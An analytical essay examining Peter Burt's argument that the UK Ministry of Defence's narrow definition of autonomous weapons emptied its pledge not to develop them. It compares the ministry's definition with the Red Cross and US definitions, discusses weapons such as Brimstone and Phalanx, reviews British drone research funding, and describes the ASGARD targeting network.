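# Peter Burt's critique of the UK government's definition of autonomous weapons

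## How the Ministry of Defence defined autonomous weapons, and why

Most people who debate autonomous weapons use the term for weapons that can find and attack a target without a human choosing it. States have discussed limits on such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty on particular kinds of arms, and the meaning of the term has been one of the obstacles. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, counted twelve official definitions. The British one was unusually narrow. From at least 2010 until it withdrew the wording, the UK Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for machines able to understand the purpose behind an order, and no such machine existed.

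Peter Burt is a researcher at Drone Wars UK, a group that investigates and campaigns against the use of armed drones. In his report *Off the Leash* (2018), he examined British research into autonomous drones and argued that the ministry's promise not to develop autonomous weapons was meaningless because of how it defined them. Burt (2019) repeated the argument more briefly in *Lethal and autonomous*.

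### The definition, clause by clause

The disputed wording appeared in the Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a guide for commanders and planning staff also known as Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2. The ministry wrote that an autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". In military usage, intent is the purpose behind an order, and a subordinate who knows it can improvise when the order no longer fits the situation. For example, a machine sent to keep a convoy from reaching a bridge would have to recognise that the convoy no longer needs stopping if it turns back. The clause requires the machine to understand someone else's purpose, not to have purposes of its own, a distinction that some critics later blurred.

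From this understanding, and from its perception of its surroundings, the machine must be able to take "appropriate action to bring about a desired state". The perception requirement is easy to meet, since even the simplest automatic device responds to sensors. The requirement that the action be "appropriate" is harder, because the machine has to work out what would serve the purpose.

An autonomous system must also be able to choose among several courses of action "without depending on human oversight and control, although these may still be present". So a machine that people supervised could still be autonomous if it was capable of operating without them. Finally, the ministry expected the overall activity of an autonomous aircraft to be predictable, while "individual actions may not be". A commander might know that the aircraft will search a valley, but not what it will do when it finds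 a truck there.

The ministry had already used almost the same wording in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2010), a short note on terminology, and in *JDN 2/11* (2011), the longer doctrine that the 2017 publication replaced. In both, it explained that autonomous systems would "in effect, be self-aware", would respond to events at least as well as a manned aircraft, and would need a human level of situational understanding. It concluded that, since nobody could yet build such a system, no unmanned aircraft in service or in development counted as autonomous. In 2017 it kept the definition but left that explanation out of its chapter on terms.

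### "Automated" and "autonomous"

Everything short of that standard was "automated". An automated system, in the ministry's sense, takes inputs from sensors and follows a predefined set of rules, so that anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. The category was roomy. An aircraft that flew a whole mission from take-off to landing without human intervention was "fully automated". In 2010 the Ministry of Defence expected that many future systems with very complex control rules would look autonomous and that people would call them so. It would still class them as automated, as long as they followed "a pre-written set of rules or instructions" and lacked human understanding. (The word "pre-written" had gone by 2011.)

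The ministry gave two main reasons for distinguishing autonomous systems from automated ones. First, manufacturers used the two words interchangeably, even about the same aircraft, and officers talking to industry, allies or the press needed to know which was meant. Second, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether each new weapon can be used lawfully. The ministry had procedures for clearing automated systems, but it expected difficulty with autonomous ones because nobody could easily or reliably predict their actions. By 2017 it was warning its staff that the British definitions mattered because UK policy on autonomous weapons, and the British reading of international law, depended on them.

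The legal reason is serious because a lawyer reviewing a weapon has to know what it will do, and a weapon that follows known rules is easier to review than one that chooses its own actions. But a weapon can follow rules and still be hard to predict. In its 2017 discussion of accountability, the Ministry of Defence observed that predictability probably falls as missions and surroundings grow more complex. A weapon that only follows rules may therefore surprise its operators in a crowded city, where a reviewer would most like to rely on the word "automated".

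Wing Commander Guy Edwards, a serving officer, made the best case for a strict meaning in *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems*, an article for the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review*. He started from the Greek meaning of "autonomous", self-governing, and from Kant's idea of autonomy as the ability to impose moral law on oneself. He argued that a machine does not govern itself, however clever it is, if a human being has programmed it, an operator has given it a mission and a politician has ordered it into action. In his view most so-called autonomous systems are highly automated, and calling them autonomous misleads the public and feeds a fear of machines running amok. He accused the US Department of Defense and some NATO documents of ignoring the literal meaning of the word. He also cited a well-known ten-level scale of automation, and thought no armed force would want its top level,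 at which the computer decides everything, "ignoring the human".

Edwards's argument has some force as a point about language, but it is too broad to be a basis for policy. On his reading, no weapon that people build and deploy could ever be autonomous, so a promise to do without such weapons would rule nothing out. He also thought the ministry had got it wrong, and faulted an earlier official definition for missing the distinction he was making. He conceded that several simple programs working together can produce behaviour that nobody can predict from the parts, and that there is no definable point at which such a system becomes "semi-autonomous". He saw no straightforward legal line between the categories.

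Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at the University of Sheffield who gave evidence to Parliament, rejected the ministry's use of the word "autonomous". He told Army Technology, in remarks published by the trade news site Airforce Technology, that the ministry had picked up a non-technical meaning related to free will. To a roboticist, an autonomous robot is just one that has sensors and is controlled only by a computer program. The ministry did not always keep to its own usage. In a 2011 publication, it described Phalanx and C-RAM, guns that shoot down incoming missiles and shells, as "fully automated", but later in the same chapter, in a passage on ethics, it referred to "autonomous weapon systems such as C-RAM".

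### The promise, and the guarantee of human control

In 2017 the Ministry of Defence added a pledge to its definition, writing that Britain "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and has no intention of developing them". It said that these systems did not yet exist and were unlikely to for many years, "if at all". In a later chapter, it specified that it meant autonomous weapons "as we describe them", with the ability to understand higher-level intent. It also gave a military reason for the pledge, arguing that commanders and politicians would hardly want a weapon that limited their own power to decide, and that British forces needed more automation instead.

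The Ministry of Defence had worded an earlier promise differently. In 2011 it said it "currently has no intention to develop systems that operate without human intervention" in the chain of command and control over weapons. The word "currently" is a hedge, and in the same sentence the ministry said it was seeking more automation. Still, an outsider could test this promise by asking whether a person had a part in the decision to fire, without needing a theory of machine understanding.

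One of the ministry's own examples shows the difference. A drone watches an area, picks out a certain type of target and reports it to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. The ministry wrote in its 2011 doctrine that it would be "only a small technical step" from there to letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors alone. This would be legal if the system could properly apply the laws of war, though the ministry thought that judging proportionality and telling civilians from combatants would probably take some form of artificial intelligence. It already thought "a degree of autonomous operation" achievable in simple settings with easily recognised targets. The 2011 promise covered a drone that fired on its own by following set rules in such a setting, but the 2017 promise did not, because the ministry's definitions classed that drone as automated rather than autonomous. In the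 2017 doctrine, the ministry reused the example of the watching drone but dropped the sentence about the small step.

The ministry also wrote that the operation of British weapons "will always be under human control", as a guarantee of oversight, authority and accountability. This assurance covered every weapon, automated or not, so it would apply to such a drone however autonomy was defined. How much it restrained anyone depended on the meaning of "control", which the ministry explained only briefly. It said that some defensive systems, such as Phalanx, could work in automatic mode, but that a person was always involved in setting the parameters. Watts wrote in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to a later House of Lords inquiry, that the Phalanx gun in this mode can reportedly track up to six targets at once, and detect, follow and engage incoming missiles without immediate human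 supervision. If setting the parameters beforehand is enough to count as human control, the machine can still choose each target.

### Definitions that turn on who picks the target

The International Committee of the Red Cross defined autonomous weapons differently. Its 2016 definition, which Burt adopted, covers any weapon with "autonomy in its critical functions", meaning selecting and attacking targets. Selecting a target includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it. The definition includes a stationary gun that performs these functions by itself, even if its software is thirty years old, but excludes a drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself if a person selects and attacks the targets.

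The American definition is close to the Red Cross's. Under Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Wyatt, in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, called this the most common definition and more realistic than the British one, though he reported the scholar Heather Roff's complaint that "select" and "engage" are open to interpretation. Neither the Red Cross nor the American definition depends on how the machine chooses its targets, so a weapon that follows a fixed list of rules can qualify as well as a far more sophisticated one. Phalanx in automatic mode meets both definitions but not the British one.

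But the two governments used their definitions for different purposes. The American directive does not forbid autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that, as Scharre (2023) noted, survived the revision unchanged. A broad definition restricts the United States little, because weapons that fall under it only have to meet a design standard and go through a review. Britain had renounced the weapons its term covered. If it had adopted the American definition without changing that promise, it would have renounced a gun already on its ships. Avoiding that conflict was a better reason to reword the promise than to define the term so that nothing fell under it.

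Britain was not entirely alone in its approach. In 2016 France described lethal autonomous weapons as future systems that "do not currently exist", and Taddeo and Blanchard considered its definition similar to the British one. NATO's definition allows for an unpredictable course of action, as Britain's did. But the French definition depends on a total absence of human supervision, and NATO's requires a system that decides and acts within set parameters to reach desired goals. Unlike the British definition, neither requires the system to understand an order's purpose.

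### The critics before Burt

Drone Wars UK had objected as early as April 2011, seven years before Burt's report. In *New MoD document recognises legal, ethical and moral issues raised by use* (2011), the group welcomed the ministry's openness about ethics but noted that the ministry's idea of autonomy differed from the one scientists and companies used. The group guessed that public perception was part of the reason. In 2010 the ministry had openly recommended another term, "remotely piloted", partly because it would ease concerns about how much control people had.

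The fuller objection came in September 2017 from Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons control and is named after the rule on weapons reviews. Its paper *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* credited the ministry with admitting that other countries used the word differently. But it called the British definition "narrow and futuristic" and said that it seriously undermined the promise. In the weapons closest to development, computers would repeatedly choose targets, and no designer would need to claim that they "understood" anything. Article 36 also complained that the ministry kept promising human control without stating how much was necessary, a problem that a better definition of autonomy would not have solved.

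In April 2018, after taking ten months of evidence from more than 200 witnesses, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence found the British definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. The committee observed that other countries defined autonomous weapons by the level of human involvement, and that Britain's requirement that a system understand intent limited the UK's role in the international talks. Airforce Technology reported that the committee wanted military and AI experts to agree within eight months on a new definition "the same, or similar" to other countries' definitions.

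Some critics overstated what the definition required. Sharkey objected that a weapon would have to be "aware and show intention", and Taddeo and Blanchard later wrote that the British definition focused on the "intention" of the system. The 2017 text referred to understanding a commander's intent, which is a lesser ability than having intentions, though the use of "self-aware" to explain the definition in 2010 and 2011 made the stronger reading natural. The committee's main finding does not depend on this distinction, because no weapon had even the lesser ability.

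The government kept its definition, and ministers turned down requests from MPs to amend the wording. Matt Hancock, then the minister responsible for digital policy, had told the committee that no internationally agreed definition existed and that the laws of war were sufficient to regulate future weapons. The ministry explained its reasoning most clearly in a May 2018 concept note on human-machine teaming, which Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) examined. The ministry wrote that even simple mechanical devices might count as autonomous in technical contexts. Its endorsed definition applied to "ethical or legal contexts", where autonomy implied agency and "no machine possesses ethical or legal autonomy". This is close to Edwards's argument from Kant and has the same consequence for the promise. The ministry also suggested that autonomy was more useful as a relative term for how far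 a system can accomplish a task by itself.

Article 36 read this as a subtle retreat and advised against rushing to replace the definition. It thought the government should instead explain what human control required when forces identify a target and decide to attack it. The *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) reached Parliament on 28 June and left the definition in place. A year later, Burt still quoted the definition as government policy.

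## Burt's argument that the definition emptied the promise

Five months after the government declined to change its definition, Burt (2018) argued in *Off the Leash* that the Ministry of Defence's promise not to develop autonomous weapons ruled out nothing that British engineers were then working on. The ministry used the term only for machines that could understand the purpose behind an order, and by its own account no such machine existed or was likely to for many years. Burt thought that people who heard the promise would take "autonomous weapons" in the ordinary sense and feel reassured.

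Burt argued that the definition "effectively places no restrictions" on British work towards what other countries would call autonomous weapons. He also argued that by treating these weapons as a remote possibility, the government could avoid the question of whether to regulate them.

Countries often promise not to develop weapons that do not exist yet, and such promises can still restrict them. A government that renounced a new kind of nerve agent would have to stop its chemists from working towards one. The British promise was empty because the ministry also classed everything short of its standard as "automated" and said it wanted more automation. A laboratory could spend years improving how a drone finds and chooses targets without coming near the forbidden category. The promise would have restricted only work on a weapon that could understand its commander's purpose.

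Article 36 had made Burt's central point a year earlier, and he took his sharpest phrases from other people. He reported that critics, whom he did not name, had accused the ministry of "sleight of hand". He took the charge of "defining away" the problem from Maziar Homayounnejad's contribution to a 2017 collection from Lancaster University. He also quoted Hayley Evans's complaint on the legal website Lawfare that the definition was so futuristic that it was hard to tell where Britain stood on simpler weapons. The launch post for Drone Wars UK's *Off the Leash* used "Sleight of hand" as a heading, though the text beneath still attributed the accusation to others.

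Burt added claims about what the ministry wanted and knew. His 2018 report said that the ministry had apparently set the definition "to suit its own convenience and political position" and, elsewhere, that it had done so partly "to play down fears". In a 2019 article he wrote that the definition allows the ministry "to pretend that it is not undertaking research into autonomous weapon systems". These charges are more serious than the charge that the promise was empty, and they need different evidence.

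### Three weapons under two definitions

The wording of the definition mattered because British forces already had weapons with some autonomous functions. Burt listed some of them in an appendix adapted from work by Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who had catalogued 273 such weapons deployed since the early 1960s. The appendix shows which of eight features, such as navigation, homing and target selection, each British weapon has. Burt offered the list only as an illustration, because the ministry had told him that it kept no central list of weapons that select targets automatically.

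The Reaper, the Royal Air Force's armed drone, has three of the eight features. According to the Ministry of Defence, it carries up to four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs, and its crew controls it by satellite. The crew chooses the targets, so neither the ministry's definition nor the Red Cross's covers the Reaper. Burt agreed that today's armed drones are not fully autonomous, no matter how much of their flying is automatic, because people still control the use of force.

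CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes two ways of aiming the original version of Brimstone, an anti-tank missile that the Royal Air Force has had since 2005. In the direct mode, the pilot designates a target before releasing the missile. The indirect mode is for targets beyond the aircraft's line of sight. The people who launch the missile choose an area, or "kill box", for it to search, but they don't choose the vehicle it will hit. Recognition software evaluates the missile's radar images to identify a vehicle in that area, which the missile then tracks and strikes.

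In this second mode, Brimstone meets the Red Cross definition. *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), which set out that definition, describes almost exactly this case, with missiles fired into an area where sensors and programming "take over" and select a target. By the ministry's standard, the missile is automated because it follows programmed rules for recognising vehicles and does not understand why its commander wants them destroyed.

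Burt noted in a footnote that Phalanx, the ship-defence gun, can make autonomous decisions on the use of force with a human "in the loop", but the ministry called it automated. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that the Red Cross definition covers air defences on warships. It also covers landmines, as "a very rudimentary autonomous weapon system".

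| | Reaper | Brimstone | Phalanx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous features in Burt's appendix, out of eight | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Who or what chooses the target | The crew | The pilot in direct mode, the missile in indirect mode | The gun, in automatic mode |
| Autonomous under the ministry's 2017 definition? | No | No | No |
| Autonomous under the Red Cross definition? | No | Yes, because of its indirect mode | Yes, because of its automatic mode |

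Reaper and Phalanx have the same number of features, but only Phalanx meets the Red Cross definition, because that definition is based on which functions a machine performs, not how many. Neither definition covers the Reaper drone, but it could carry a missile that the Red Cross definition covers. According to CSIS, a Reaper test-fired a later version of Brimstone in the United States in 2013 and 2014.

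The Red Cross definition has a practical weakness because it depends on what a weapon can do, and its owner may not use every capability. The trade publication UST Media reported that British rules of engagement over Syria and Iraq required crews to identify the target visually and lock on before launch. Crews therefore used Brimstone's laser guidance, which kept it under human control until impact, and did not use its autonomous capability. Watts, who has catalogued air defences and loitering munitions from public sources, found that outsiders generally cannot verify the operator's role in authorising a strike. If Britain had adopted the broader definition, people outside the ministry could have held it to a clearer promise, but they could not always have checked whether the ministry was keeping it.

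### Was the promise misleading, or only weak?

The best defence of the ministry is that its promise was weak but not deceptive. It printed its definition a few lines above the promise, warned that other countries and manufacturers used the words differently, and told staff to check which meaning people had in mind. Anyone who read the whole document could work out that the promise covered very little.

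That defence works for planners at headquarters, but less well for the public. The Ministry of Defence wrote that its publication might also serve as a guide for politicians, the media and the general public. In the summary at the end of the chapter on law and ethics, the ministry stated that Britain has no intention of developing "autonomous weapon systems", without the qualifiers "fully" and "as we describe them". It added in the next item that the words mean different things to different organisations, but a reporter quoting the promise could easily omit that caveat.

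Even people close to the armed forces used "autonomous" in the ordinary sense. Burt quoted Rear Admiral Paul Bennett, who said at an arms fair in September 2017, the month the doctrine appeared, that the Royal Navy was determined to "embrace autonomy as the future". Burt thought this was hard to reconcile with the promise. The quotation is weak evidence of that, because it does not mention weapons. It is better evidence that newspaper readers were unlikely to keep to the ministry's meaning, since even an admiral did not. The RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone* similarly describes Brimstone as a missile that crews can use "autonomously to identify its target". In The Telegraph's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute called the first version of Brimstone the nearest thing to a fully autonomous weapon in the war in Ukraine.

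The law professor Noam Lubell told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee about a further consequence. At times, he said, either Britain or the United States had said that it used certain systems under human supervision, while the other, talking about the same systems, said that it did not have them and never would. Anyone comparing the two statements would have wrongly concluded that the countries had different weapons.

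Burt presented no poll or other direct evidence of how the public understood the promise, so his claim that people were reassured is an inference, though a reasonable one. The promise was weak as the ministry wrote it, with the definition alongside. It became misleading when people repeated it without the definition, which the ministry's own summary made easy to do.

### Whether the promise of human control fills the gap

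The ministry's other promise, that its weapons would always be under human control, did cover automated ones. Burt replied that the ministry had described this only as "current UK policy", and that "the key word here is 'current'". Policy changes with governments and circumstances. He pointed out that war planners had come to accept aerial bombing, submarine attacks and atomic weapons, all of which had at first met ethical opposition.

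This warning is fair, but it applies to any policy, including one based on the definition Burt preferred, so it supports his call for a treaty more than his complaint about the definition.

A stronger reply is that the ministry counted both Brimstone and Phalanx as being under human control, so it could not have meant by that term that a person approves each target. A drone sent to destroy any tank in a certain valley could therefore be under human control too. The ICRC distinguishes control over a weapon's design, over the decision to use it, and over its operation once it is active. It asks whether control at the first two stages can make up for having little or none at the third, a question the ministry did not answer in its promise.

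The promise still had some value. In a passage that Burt's policy chapter does not discuss, the Ministry of Defence wrote that on long missions in complex situations, whoever held legal responsibility would have to exercise "some level of supervision throughout". It inferred that an armed aircraft would need a two-way data link to its controllers, though perhaps not a continuous one. This would exclude a drone that hunts for days and cannot be recalled, but a supervisor would not have to approve each attack. Supervision can also be weak in practice. Watts reported that operators of air defence systems have become passive supervisors and sometimes appear to have lost track of how the systems were choosing targets.

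### Weapons that already exist

Burt's own use of terms causes another difficulty. He adopted the definition used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), but also wrote that "fully autonomous" weapons "do not yet exist". According to the ICRC, weapons in use today already "select and attack targets without human intervention". The ICRC still holds this view, and ICRC (2026) has a chapter on existing military practices in the use of autonomous weapons.

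Burt reconciled the two positions with the words "fully" and "truly", which he did not define. He wrote that Phalanx does not qualify because people intervene at specific points and so keep control over the use of force. Yet five pages later he wrote that such systems are meant to fire autonomously, under overall human supervision, when people have no time to respond. He also wrote that no weapon could yet make "intelligent" targeting decisions. That standard is close to the kind of test he criticised the ministry for using, since the Red Cross definition does not require intelligence.

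The weapons in Burt's category were closer to existing than those in the ministry's, although the ministry could have replied that his category was as empty as its own. Burt cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had told a parliamentary group that a competent team could develop a small armed autonomous drone and field it in large numbers within eighteen months to two years. The ministry did not expect the machines it had renounced to exist for many years.

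Burt would have had a stronger case if he had kept to the Red Cross definition throughout. Under that definition, the promise was worse than empty, because its claim that Britain "does not possess" such weapons was false. But he would then have had to say what Britain should do about Phalanx and Brimstone.

Witnesses at the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee disagreed about how serious this problem is. Lubell said that it is very difficult to write a definition that leaves out weapons in use for decades, such as certain homing missiles from the 1980s. He preferred rules that apply to any weapon, without first defining an autonomous one. Hinds did not mind that the Red Cross definition includes existing weapons. The Red Cross wants to start with everything that selects and attacks targets by itself, then ban the weapons whose effects people cannot control and those designed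 and used to attack people. The others, probably including Phalanx, would face limits on, for example, where and for how long they operate. Under this scheme, Britain could have admitted to having autonomous weapons and still renounced the most dangerous kinds.

### Effect and motive

Burt needed only the ministry's own texts to show that the promise restricted almost nothing at the time. That conclusion would hold even if every official had acted in good faith. He needed evidence of officials' motives to show that the ministry chose its definition for convenience or to calm the public, but he cited no internal papers or testimony on this point.

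Officials cannot have invented the definition to empty the pledge, because the ministry was already using almost the same definition in 2010, seven years before it made the pledge in this form. But the ministry did replace its 2011 promise, which was based on human intervention, with one based on machine understanding. That change is better evidence for Burt's suspicion than anything in his policy chapter, though it does not prove what officials intended.

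Burt's charge is also more plausible as an explanation of why the government kept the definition. By June 2018 it knew about the objections but had no plans to change the wording. Since 2015 it had declined to support moves towards a ban at the United Nations talks, saying that existing law was sufficient. Burt concluded that it wanted "to keep its options open". This fits the facts, but so does the ministry's stated view that only a moral or legal agent could be autonomous in the relevant sense. Burt mentioned another explanation, that the government feared a ban would hinder civilian research into artificial intelligence and robotics. He answered that governments already control encryption and nuclear, biological and chemical science without stifling research. Even if he was right, the government may still have had that fear.

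In 2018 Burt wrote that the ministry's statements sounded reassuring, "as they have been designed to be", but in 2019 he wrote only that this was "presumably" the purpose. His 2019 article also made a stronger claim, that the ministry could "pretend", which implies knowing the truth. An official who sincerely accepted the ministry's definition would not have been pretending. The texts support a narrower claim, that under its definition the ministry could truthfully deny developing autonomous weapons while funding work that most other governments would describe that way.

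In November 2018, Burt recommended that the government follow the House of Lords committee and align its definition with those of other states and international institutions, which the government had already refused to do. He said Britain could not otherwise take a meaningful part in international discussions. He also made separate recommendations about the promise itself. He asked for a binding political commitment never to use fully autonomous weapons and for human control over all attacks, with commanders who understood both the weapon and the situation in which they were using it. He made no exception for defensive guns such as Phalanx, so the government would still have had to decide whether switching Phalanx to automatic mode counted as controlling its attacks.

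## Whether British weapons research contradicts the promise

The narrow definition mattered more because people in Britain were working on the weapons it left out. The longest chapter of Burt's 2018 report surveyed British research. He concluded that the Ministry of Defence, its contractors and several universities were working on "technology which would enable weaponised drones to undertake autonomous missions", despite the ministry's "no intention" pledge.

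### The 2018 survey

Burt used government publications, company websites, job advertisements and the trade press, and called the result a "peep behind the curtain". Between November 2017 and March 2018, Drone Wars UK also sent Freedom of Information requests to twelve universities with departments likely to work on drones or autonomy. It asked them to list every project in those departments since January 2015 that had been funded by the ministry or one of three arms companies (BAE Systems, Thales and QinetiQ).

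Six universities said how much relevant funding they had received, four reported none, Bristol withheld details of its work for the ministry, and Oxford had not fully answered when Burt published. The grants that Burt attributed to the ministry or its research arm, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, total about £1.9 million. Imperial College received almost three quarters of that. It refused to name three projects, worth £1.13 million in total, because the laboratory had told it that the titles could reveal the direction of military research. Burt understood that they concerned sensor networks and visualisation. These three projects account for more than half of the £1.9 million, and outsiders cannot tell whether they had anything to do with choosing targets.

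Much of the other work clearly did not contradict the promise. Loughborough studied how to keep small drones steady in gusts, and Liverpool's largest grant, £346,000 from BAE Systems, paid for modelling the air flow around a new warship. Burt wrote that the survey was not authoritative, that some of the projects might have nothing to do with drones or autonomy, and that he had probably missed others. He did miss work at Edinburgh, Sheffield and Southampton, which reported nothing relevant from the departments he asked about but were on a separate list of fourteen universities working on the laboratory's intelligence and data programme.

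The larger sums went to industry and to the laboratory's own programmes.

| Work | Sum | Who paid | Connection with targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taranis, a prototype stealth drone | Over £200 million from 2006 | The ministry and industry, half each | Searched for targets in flight tests |
| Sensor technology | About £25.2 million in 2015–16 | The defence laboratory | Indirect, and not only for drones |
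| Unmanned air systems | About £14.4 million in 2015–16 | The defence laboratory | Mixed |
| Three unnamed projects at Imperial | £1.13 million | The defence laboratory | Unknown |
| Identifying ships through turbulent air, Cambridge | £121,483 | The defence laboratory | Could help to identify targets |
| Steadying small drones in gusts, Loughborough | £39,783 | The defence laboratory, through BAE Systems | None |

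Part of the spending on unmanned aircraft went to the Autonomous Systems Underpinning Research programme, which the laboratory started in 2013 and BAE Systems led. Its purpose was to develop the science and technology for "intelligent unmanned systems". Burt gave no total for the programme, and the university grants he traced from it were small, between £11,000 and £42,000. In one industrial project that came close to targeting, Blue Bear and Deep Vision worked on having a high-flying drone identify a target and hand it over to a smaller drone below to track. In another project, researchers designed a system that let one operator run four drone missions at once, with an on-screen assistant that detected unforeseen situations and suggested solutions.

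The Taranis drone is Burt's strongest example, because it combined many of these functions in one aircraft. BAE Systems flew it in Australia in 2013 and 2014 and began a third phase of trials in 2015. A BAE test engineer said that in autonomous mode the drone plotted its own route within a set boundary and searched for a target. According to the company's leaflet, it would then send the targets it found to mission command for verification. The Ministry of Defence called Taranis "fully autonomous", although it could not have been under the ministry's own definition.

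Burt went further and wrote that Taranis "appears to have the capacity to identify and attack targets autonomously". His evidence was mainly press interviews from 2016. Clive Marrison, who managed the programme for BAE, said that British rules of engagement would very probably still require a person to decide on targets, but that the rules "could change". This is good evidence that BAE was allowing for the possibility that the armed forces might one day need a drone that could strike by itself. It doesn't show that Taranis ever attacked anything without a person's approval, and nobody planned to put it into production. Burt himself put a question mark beside Taranis when he placed it under "autonomous system" on a diagram.

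### Would an autonomous weapon come from existing parts?

Burt expected an autonomous weapon to emerge from engineers combining existing parts, which he called "building blocks", rather than from a British programme with the declared aim of building one. For example, new software could let a remotely piloted drone fly itself, or an air force could fit an unarmed drone with highly automated munitions. He pointed out that the American Predator had developed over thirty years from a simple reconnaissance aircraft into one used to hunt and kill.

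Using a classification from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Burt went through the functions such a drone would need, from navigation and fault detection to firing. Some were already well advanced, but target recognition was not. The software compared sensor data with a library of known signatures and worked only for large or distinctive objects, such as tanks and radars, in uncluttered surroundings. Deciding whether an attack would be lawful was harder still. NATO forces already used American software to estimate how many civilians a strike would harm. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer whom Burt cited, thought an autonomous weapon could make this estimate because it was mostly quantitative. He saw deciding whether the harm was proportionate to the military gain as a matter of judgement, but did not rule out a machine one day making that decision.

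The ministry had made a similar forecast in its 2011 doctrine. As Burt noted, it thought unmanned aircraft would inevitably one day "independently locate and attack mobile targets" with proper discrimination and proportionality, though "probably not much before 2030". The ministry also described letting a drone fire without permission as only a small technical step there. If that is right, a promise that applies only to the finished weapon gives the public very little warning, because most of the work is done before the promise is broken.

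The Independent's *UK government developing flying 'killer robots', investigation reveals* reported that the ministry's innovation fund, the Defence and Security Accelerator, was paying for research on weapons able to kill without direct human input. Burt was more careful in the same article, speaking of "underpinning technology" and calling a truly autonomous lethal drone "a real possibility" in the foreseeable future. A ministry spokesperson said it had no intent to develop weapons "that operate entirely without human input". That statement was closer to its 2011 promise than to its 2017 definition, although "entirely" could still allow weapons that operate with very little human input.

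### What Drone Wars UK conceded in 2020

Drone Wars UK updated the survey in May 2020 with *XLUUVs, Swarms, and STARTLE*, which has no named author. The group said that none of the projects it listed was intended "to directly develop a lethal autonomous weapon system", but that engineers could later combine the results into such a weapon. It also claimed that many of the systems could be armed and made to operate beyond human control "with relatively little difficulty".

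There were more projects than in 2018, and they were more visible. The government had announced £183 million over three years for army robots, including small drones and remotely operated fighting vehicles. The navy was testing STARTLE, software that detects and evaluates threats to a ship, and had ordered a £1 million test submarine. The navy hoped that later versions of the submarine would stay underwater for up to three months, identify hostile targets and report them to a base. The Royal Air Force had set up a squadron to experiment with swarms of drones that could overwhelm an enemy's air defences.

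Drone Wars UK offered little support for the words "relatively little difficulty". Its best evidence is a kit, tested at an army exercise on Salisbury Plain in 2018, that converts an ordinary vehicle to remote or semi-autonomous driving within a few hours. But a converted vehicle would still need software for a harder task, telling an enemy vehicle from a civilian one in a cluttered place. Burt had described this as a serious obstacle only eighteen months earlier.

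The group may, however, have conceded too much. In December 2019, the ministry's accelerator awarded £2 million to eighteen projects on defence against small drones. It wanted systems that would use "autonomous decision-making mechanisms" to detect, track and destroy them. Such a system would be less alarming than the "killer robot" in the group's text because its targets would be machines. But if it selected and attacked them without waiting for a person, it would still meet the Red Cross definition, as Phalanx does in automatic mode.

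A ministry is developing an autonomous weapon when it asks for one that will select and attack targets by itself, or pays someone to combine components for that purpose. Funding the components alone is not enough, because they have other uses. Gust control is useful to any small aircraft, and software that recognises tanks is useful to a crew that makes every decision itself. Burt showed no request for an autonomous weapon. His closest evidence was Marrison's remark about Taranis, which concerned a need that might arise later.

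His research therefore did not prove the pledge false, even if "autonomous weapons" had its ordinary meaning. It did show that the ministry was paying for much of what it would need if it changed its mind, which supports his view that the government wanted to keep its options open. A general promise about intentions does not show how far that preparation has gone. Burt also recommended that the government publish a yearly list, with budgets, of the research it funds on military autonomy and artificial intelligence. This would have helped more than the pledge, because outsiders could have seen when separate projects began to be combined.

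Drone Wars UK has not always kept to its own concession. Its article *MoD AI projects list shows UK is developing technology* discusses a list of the ministry's AI projects, several of them for identifying targets in video, satellite images and radar. In the article, the group defensibly calls such work "an important step towards" autonomous weapons. But the full headline refers to technology "that allows autonomous drones to kill", and identifying a target does not by itself allow a drone to do that.

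### ASGARD and the Digital Targeting Web

Since 2024 the ministry has been combining the parts, more in a network than in any single weapon. ASGARD, which it announced in October 2024, connects the British Army's sensors to its weapons and uses AI to find targets and suggest how to attack them. Soldiers tried it in Estonia in May 2025. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) and the group's earlier posts give the main public details.

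In the Estonian trial, software from the German company Helsing identified targets in sensor data. The network passed the targets to another program, PRIISM, for legal review, an estimate of collateral damage and the choice of a suitable weapon. The army could then attack with drones that destroy themselves on impact. General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the army, said that a process which might once have taken hours or days now took seconds or minutes. The system combines several of Burt's building blocks, including the damage estimate.

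The work has continued since. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that had won places on a four-year arrangement to develop software for the "Decide" stage, between finding a target and striking it. *ARX robot first to plug into British Army's ASGARD network* (West, 2026) reports that a ground robot fed targets into ASGARD in Kenya. The robot's maker, ARX Robotics, says this made the whole process ten times faster.

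ASGARD is the army's part of the Digital Targeting Web, which is meant to link sensors, commanders and weapons across all the armed forces. According to RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a November 2026 think-tank paper, the ministry announced the web in May 2025. In the Strategic Defence Review a month later, the government pledged more than £1 billion for it. It promised a basic version in 2026 and the full web in 2027. RUSI found strong foundations but gaps in carrying out the plan, and recommended testing the system at a realistic scale.

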